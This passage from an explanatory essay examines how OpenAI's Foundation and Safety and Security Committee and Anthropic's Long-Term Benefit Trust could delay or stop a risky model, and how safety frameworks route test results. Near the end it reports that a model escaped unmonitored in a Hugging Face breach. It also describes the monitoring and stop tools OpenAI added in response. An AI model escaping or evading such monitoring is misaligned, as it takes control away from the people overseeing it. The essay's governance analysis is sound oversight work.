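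The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Returns are no longer capped. The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion.

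The size of the stake was controversial. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. That would have given it more money for charity, but not necessarily more reason to be careful. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents it as an advantage that the Foundation's stake grows with the company's success, but this also creates a conflict of interest. If a delayed launch took 1% off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases.

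The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. The terms of these shares appear in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. As long as the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself, or, outside certain acquisitions, to create new shares that vote on directors. This deals with the takeover problem that worried Gadinis, because the Foundation could refuse a bid for OpenAI even at twice the market price.

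The memorandum also requires the company's directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is a big change from a benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests. If Harrow, the invented developer, had such a rule, its directors could not consider the $400 million that six weeks of extra testing would cost. They could consider only whether waiting served humanity better, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster would be a strong reason to wait.

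But a director who wants to launch can find reasons that don't mention money. If Harrow waits, a careless rival may win its customers and set the direction of the technology, which would arguably be worse for humanity. Many people at frontier developers sincerely believe arguments of this kind, and the rule still allows them, although they are the most persuasive reason for rushing. The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. An order for more computing power makes later delays more expensive, but it might look like an ordinary business decision and so fall outside the rule.

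### Who could enforce the terms?

Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue an ordinary benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance interests. OpenAI has also made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California can take disputes over its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet it twice a year. The company must publish a report on its mission at least annually, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.

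The attorneys general will probably watch large transactions more closely than model launches. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. The memorandum has no similar arrangement for reviewing a model's test results. If the Foundation approved the release of a dangerous model in good faith, the attorneys general might not find out, and they would struggle to show a breach if they did.

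The Foundation can also give up its control, because the memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish the Class N shares to the Foundation's board. California would get notice of changes to the company's charter that weakened those shares, and might sue, but it has no explicit veto.

Since Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, nine of its eleven directors have also sat on the company board they are supposed to supervise. The company's list from mid-2026 has eight Foundation directors, seven of them, including Altman, on both boards. In July the Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

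OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. Directors who attend the company's meetings do learn much more than directors who receive a summary, and the 2023 board suffered badly from knowing too little. But people who have just approved a product's sales plan as company directors will find it hard to judge its launch afresh as Foundation directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gives stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but she said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on their duties to the mission, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

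Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman is evidence that it tried, but the attempt failed, so it does little to support OpenAI's case.

The Foundation also lost some leverage over Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to end when OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. They now run to 2032 and cover models built after such a declaration, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*, an essay on the restructuring.

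### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the part of the Foundation's board that could stop a particular model. At first, it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman as members. Five of the company's technical and policy staff, including its chief scientist and its head of security, joined them. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days, which meant Altman was helping to judge processes that he ran.

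The review led to a better-designed committee. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Altman was no longer on it. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

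The 2025 agreements keep the SSC inside the Foundation and let it require the company to take safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds. This power is a veto in the sense used here, because the agreements put no time limit on a halt. The clause matters because a safety framework can only set thresholds for dangers that somebody anticipated. If Harrow's biology results were strange but below the threshold, a committee with this power could still stop the launch.

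It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company. The halting clause mentions only release. But the California memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, and it describes the committee's remit as model "development and deployment". The chair could argue that this covers training and internal use. The company could reply that the same clause requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice", and that the committee's practice had been to review launches. The dispute matters a lot if the main worry is loss of control, which could happen before a model is released.

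Kolter has described the committee's powers more mildly than the agreements do. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had. He would not say whether it had ever used that authority, citing confidentiality. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about the committee, especially if it could hire its own staff. Without staff, a handful of part-time directors must rely on what the company's safety teams show them. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides on a release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in.

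As chair, Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The attorneys general also gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who is not on the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer at the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* wrongly put him on both boards. If the SSC's other members have not changed since 2024, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

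Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The Foundation's announcement says that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This almost certainly refers to his government work, because the same recusal on the SSC would leave him with nothing to do there.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he warned that the figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by results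 they could verify.

A committee member who believes this has good reason to use a veto. Some readers of the statement doubted that Christiano would. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, said the affiliation had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to act with less integrity. Others asked about the non-disparagement agreement he had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had not publicly discussed. Christiano replied with an account of what had happened and said he held no OpenAI equity, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. He still has only one vote on a committee whose decisions are confidential, so the public may never learn whether he changed any of them.

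### *Musk v. OpenAI* and the plan to list

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" to which he had given $38 million. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and several directors from 2023 testified about Altman's dismissal, as SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

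Musk lost on timing. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found unanimously that he had waited too long, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had argued that he understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. He said he would appeal. (An appeal that xAI brought that summer concerns trade secrets, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains, and not the charity.)

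The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, partly because it had produced so much value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their testimony is a sensible answer to a claim that someone looted a charity, but it doesn't show whether the nonprofit has made the company's models safer.

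OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to list its shares, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It then delayed the listing. Asked in November whether the company would be ready in 2027, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, replied "I think so", according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). By early December OpenAI had set no date.

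People who bought OpenAI stock on the market could not elect any directors unless the Foundation agreed to change the terms of its Class N shares. Their influence would come from the company's need for their money. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish article that relays several American reports, says OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and expected to use another $40 billion in 2027. Its annualised revenue in November was about 20% below an internal target, and it had reportedly raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors.

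In a December memo described in the same article, Brockman told staff that OpenAI would become a public company, that its business figures would face closer scrutiny, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. The memo was about revenue, not safety, so it broke none of the promises to the attorneys general. But a six-week delay is about a quarter of a six-month project, and the SSC would have to ask for it from managers who had just received those instructions.

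## Can an independent trust hold a company to its safety mission? The case of Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it supervises, so it loses money when a safety decision costs OpenAI sales. Anthropic's founders tried to avoid that conflict. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that they left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They started Anthropic in 2021, and two years later they set up a trust, run by outsiders with no financial stake in the company, that would eventually choose most of its directors. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public, which brought in the kind of investor whose influence the trust is supposed to limit.

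### The trust as Anthropic designed it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which Delaware lets trustees run for a stated aim. Its aim is the public benefit that Anthropic's charter names, combined with making a profit. Trustees usually hold property for particular people instead, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as five "financially disinterested" people, so they would lose nothing if a delayed launch took 1% off the company's value.

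The trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which carry the right to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how the company phased in this right. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by ailabwatch, dates the last step to November 2024. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

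Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. The trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain large steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The notice presumably lets the trustees act through their directors, though it may not give them long. An earlier charter allowed five days before a sale of stock with half the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

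If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company can sue them, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public can't. This is odd, because the trust is meant to restrain the same people who can enforce it. An investor is much more likely to sue over a launch the trust delayed than over one it allowed.

### Who the trustees are

The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Both left the trust within a year of Anthropic naming them. The other three came from charities, including Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and now chairs the trust.

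Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The trust has also recruited Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve for eight years. Anthropic said that he would contribute to its economic research, among other things, and that trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions.

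Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of these, the appointments made since Christiano left have covered AI safety least well. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That seems right, though it doesn't necessarily stop the trust from working. Trustees can choose sensible directors without being able to run biology tests, and a former central banker has experience with unpopular decisions. But they depend on other people to tell them when a test result is alarming. Anthropic's safety policy lets them ask for outside review of the company's risk reports, which helps if they know when to use it.

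### Who votes on what after the listing

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them |
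| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to Anthropic's profits. General matters are the ordinary questions stockholders vote on, including who fills the board seats the trust does not control.

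The co-founders hold their single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of them can decide how to vote the share. Together they own only about 10% of Anthropic, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports, and their 50.1% of the votes does not shrink if they sell stock or the company issues more.

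The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the filing and finds no such share in the first. Under that draft, public stockholders would presumably have decided general matters and elected a minority of the board. The founders therefore appear to have taken power from future investors without changing the trust's board majority.

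The founders' share has no fixed end date. If fewer than three of the seven remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels Classes F and E without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, and the trust would be the most powerful body remaining.

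In early October the trust's directors on Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, who was elected by investors.

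Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Narasimhan, a drug-company executive, has spent years judging whether test results justify selling a product. But neither man is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is chaired by a machine learning professor and includes Christiano.

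Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board. Such companies are exempt from some rules that protect ordinary stockholders, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

Trading began on 19 November. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took the total raised to more than $107 billion. WGCU calls the public offering the largest in history. The shares closed that day at $97.17.

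### If the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has a model with the same odd biology results as the one at Harrow, the invented developer, and plans to launch it in eight days. All seven board seats are full, and the directors vote 5–2 to go ahead, with two of the trust's four directors in favour.

The trustees can remove those two directors and elect replacements. If the replacements want to wait, the board is 4–3 against the launch and can order the chief executive to postpone it. The board can also dismiss him, which the trust cannot do directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The founders cannot keep the two directors in office, because their 50.1% does not count in elections for the trust's seats.

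For this to work within eight days, the trustees have to hear about the dispute, agree among themselves and find two people willing to join the board of a company worth over $1 trillion while the dispute continues. The new directors will owe their duties to Anthropic, not the trust, so they may read the test results and side with management. The chief executive usually decides on releases, so the board might never have voted on this one unless a director had insisted.

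An empty seat weakens the trust further. With six directors, the trust's three can tie with the other three, and under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So in October 2026 the trust had a right to a majority of the board but could lose a tied vote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. loops urged the trust to fill the seat.

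Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic describes the trust's power over directors but mentions no veto over releases. The two accounts may be compatible, since people who choose most of a board can block nearly anything through it, given enough time.

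### If public stockholders want faster releases

Now suppose investors propose that Anthropic launch its models sooner, but the trust and the founders are content with a cautious schedule. Even if every Class A share votes in favour, the proposal gets 49.9% and the founders defeat it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Alphabet, Google's parent, and Amazon each own roughly a tenth of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), but their shares don't vote.

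Investors have one chance to prevail, which is when the founders cannot agree and their votes are divided in the same proportions as everyone else's. The founders cannot tie if all seven vote yes or no, but if one has left, the other six could split 3–3. If 70% of the other shareholders' votes then favoured faster releases, 70% of the founders' votes would count in favour too, and the proposal would pass easily. The trust's directors would keep their seats and their majority, though, and could go on delaying launches.

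A hostile bidder would meet the same obstacles. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic told investors its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder. A lawsuit is not much more likely to succeed, because the law requires so little of a benefit corporation's directors. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also warned investors that its mission might lead it to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

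Investors can still sell their shares. A falling price makes raising money more expensive and leaves employees poorer, but Anthropic could probably withstand that for a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, before it listed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or less than $8 billion every six weeks, and delaying a model would put only part of that at risk.

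A long delay would be much harder to afford. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $67 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic owes about half of the total to Google and Amazon, which have no votes. The founders and the trust can ignore a stockholder proposal, but the company still needs enough sales to pay for the computing power.

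### If the founders want to weaken the trust

The rules for changing the trust limit its strength. In 2023, most ways of changing it required the trustees' consent, but Anthropic included what Morley and colleagues call a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust's powers without that consent. The required majority would grow over time.

People disagreed about whether this failsafe, which Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch", was a flaw. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the worry that stockholders might be able to overrule the trust on terms the company had not published. Fried and Reiter, who had warned about mission guardians who answer to nobody, counted the failsafe in Anthropic's favour.

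In the charter in force just before the listing, however, loops found nothing that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T shares into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz, who studied the registration statement in detail, thinks the new rules let the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. He says employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The cover of the filing is consistent with his account but does not confirm it. On the cover, Anthropic says that Class E can vote on "certain limited matters", which it does not list, and that the founders' 50.1% applies to general matters.

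The exact majority required would make a big difference. If a change needed 75% of the general vote, for example, the founders would have 50.1% and need about half of the remaining votes, which would mean persuading a lot of outside investors. If it needed only the founders' share and a majority of Class E, they could make the change without any outside investors.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is strong against investors but weak against founders who have the staff's support. OpenAI's board was in roughly that position in November 2023, although OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's staff could simply vote.

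There is a decent case for giving employees this role. Some of them understand the models better than any trustee, and people who give their shares away probably care more about the mission than the average investor. Somebody should also be able to correct trustees who act foolishly. But a fall in the share price reduces what employees can donate, and in a dispute like this one they would be deciding whether anyone may restrain their employer.

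### Is this a better design than OpenAI's?

Anthropic's structure protects it from investors who want to trade safety for profit, without putting one person in charge. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote everybody else at Meta, whereas Dario Amodei needs three other founders to win a general vote, and all seven founders together cannot choose most of the board. Anthropic's trustees also have no stock to protect, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they supervise.

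Critics can answer that the seven founders are hardly independent checks on one another. They left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, and two of them are siblings. Each held stock worth around $20 billion at the offering price, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost the group about $1.5 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they personally have much less to lose, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want a high share price.

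The trust's dependence on directors is a more serious weakness, because it means the trust suits slow problems better than sudden ones. If a chief executive repeatedly overrode the safety team over a year, the trustees would have time to notice, gather evidence and change the board. They would have much less chance of stopping a reckless launch that was only days away. The trust's defenders might fairly say that trustees would need their own technical staff to veto individual launches, and that directors are better placed to judge because they have full-time access to the company's managers.

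Nobody knows whether the trustees would act in either case. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post distinguished governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that is "ineffective in practice". OpenAI's old board had ample legal power and still lost. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly removed a director or opposed Amodei on anything important, and they left a board seat empty for about five months in the year the company went public. The vacancy isn't encouraging, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a slow search for a good candidate.

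Anthropic's decision later in November to delay training its next model suggests that public stockholders had not yet made the company less willing to wait. It is much weaker evidence about the trust, because Amodei announced the delay himself and nobody had to overrule him.

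## How does a safety finding reach someone who can stop a model?

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act on a dangerous model only if they hear about it in time. The first people to know are usually a few specialists who ran a test and who work several levels below anyone who can postpone a launch. A safety framework sets out how their finding is reported upwards and who makes the final decision. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

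### Why write the rule in advance?

A complete framework has four parts: a capability threshold, which describes something a model shouldn't be able to do without extra protection; a test of whether the model can do it; a safeguard the company must have in place if the model can; and a named person who signs the decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model crosses it if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must protect such a model against theft and misuse before releasing it. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat would cross the "Critical" threshold, which requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

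Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, adopts a similar threshold in January. Forty volunteers with basic training will use the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment. If at least half succeed, Harrow will delay the model's release until its filters pass a harder test. The chief executive signs and publishes the rule. In September, a week before launch, 24 of the volunteers succeed, and a six-week delay would cost $400 million.

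Without the rule, the chief executive would have to decide whether 60% is alarming, and anyone who wants to launch could argue that it isn't. They could say that the stand-in may be easier than the real experiment, or that the volunteers may have been unusually able, and they might be right. But in January the chief executive agreed that half was too many, before anyone knew which model would fail or what a delay would cost. Launching anyway would mean breaking a public promise in front of the staff who ran the test.

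California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives company frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the ones they publish. But OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement and keeps its Preparedness Framework separate. Anthropic also handles the law's specific requirements in separate documents. Breaking either company's better-known policy therefore does not automatically breach SB 53.

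A close result is much harder to deal with. Suppose only 18 of Harrow's 40 volunteers succeed, or 45%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and without other evidence there would be roughly a one in four chance that it was above half. Testing 160 volunteers would narrow the range only to about 37% to 53% if the success rate stayed the same. Harrow could spend the six weeks on more testing and still not know whether the true rate was above half.

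### From a test to the chief executive at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, relies on risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Its specialists assess the dangers and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak reasoning, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.

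The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any training or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report, the internal comments and the decision afterwards.

The Responsible Scaling Officer runs the policy. The officer approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and decides how to interpret the policy. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who, as a co-founder, had little independence from the business. A report needs approval from both the officer and the chief executive, which appears to give the officer a veto, but Anthropic's published governance rules don't cover what happens if the two disagree or who may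 dismiss the officer.

The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The trustees can then refuse approval, which is much quicker than using their shares to replace directors.

Outside review is required only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to respond, so their comments may arrive five weeks after the chief executive's decision. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews before the board and trust consider a report, but does not yet require this.

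If Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis rather than wait for its next risk report. Its registration statement for investors describes the release decision in looser terms. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, a group called the Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this process.

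So investors know that Anthropic may hold back a model, but not what result would require it to. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, asks who would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust, and who ensures that management seeks their approval when required. Few outside investors could take the matter to court, because they must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year to enforce the trust agreement.

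If Harrow followed Anthropic's procedure with its 45% result, the specialists drafting the report would make the first choice. Anthropic's biology threshold describes a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and it has no figure like Harrow's 50%. The specialists would have to decide whether 45% counts as significant help, and whether to write that the model is below the threshold or that they can't rule out that it has crossed it. Colleagues who disagreed could get their objections to the chief executive, but could not insist on different wording.

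The chief executive and the officer then judge the assessment. To go ahead, they need approval from the board and the trust if they argue mainly that rivals' models already give the same help, but they need only send the report on if they argue that the model is below the threshold. A chief executive in a hurry has a reason to prefer the second argument, and a result of 45% allows it. The trustees could still ask for an outside review if they noticed the range of error.

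### From a test to the committee at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests, which staff can easily repeat for each new version of a model. Some of these tests can rule out a dangerous capability. If they don't, staff use slower methods, such as trials by human experts, before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. They record their conclusion in a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report.

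Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from across OpenAI. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees the leadership's decisions.

The SSC, which can halt a release, comes last in this chain. If its members first hear of a worrying result after the leadership has approved a launch, then to stop it they have to overturn their colleagues' decision, which may already have been announced.

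The framework's firmest rule is that OpenAI must halt further development if a model reaches the Critical threshold before the company has specified good enough safeguards for that level. OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also writes the safeguard standard whose absence triggers a halt, so it can end a halt by specifying a standard that it believes it can meet.

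Harrow's 45% would probably be interpreted more cautiously under OpenAI's procedure than under Anthropic's. OpenAI treats a single round of test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to prompt or equip it. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. If Harrow did the same, it would need the High safeguards before launch.

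But OpenAI presents this as an example of its caution, and staff still have to choose a safety margin and reach what it calls "a holistic judgment". They might apply the safeguards at 45% but not at 35%, even though the plausible range for 35% also just about reaches 50%.

The advisory group then has to decide what to recommend. If it asks for six more weeks and the leadership refuses, the dispute may reach the SSC with only days to go. Someone would then have to show the SSC's members the range as well as the 45%.

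### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The breach exposed a weakness in safeguards that staff switch on only after deciding that a model is dangerous, because those safeguards stay off if staff underestimate the model.

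OpenAI has since taken some of that judgement away. It now requires monitoring whenever reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is used to train a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Since 7 August it has also monitored Astra whenever the model uses tools. The monitoring software checks every token, or fragment of text, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

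This adds about 20% to the computing required, so a run that would occupy 10,000 chips needs the equivalent of 2,000 more. A manager can no longer avoid the extra computing by deciding that a model is probably harmless. Somebody still has to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol, but that is an easier question.

Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the company's models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies use.

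A safety case would require staff to argue, long before launch, that a run was safe enough to continue, whereas a threshold triggers extra safeguards only after somebody finds evidence that a model is dangerous. Harrow's team could not meet that requirement just by pointing out that 45% is less than half. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

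In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages of a model's life. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Its *Safety* news page for that month lists Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". Such a tool would be useful because a decision to stop a model has little value if nobody can find all its running copies.

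OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and internal systems, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. California had just sued the company, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Outside assessors who publish their findings make it harder to hide a result, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a run.

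### Four other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have similar frameworks. Frontier developers do much of their testing in-house, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. This testing includes red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards.

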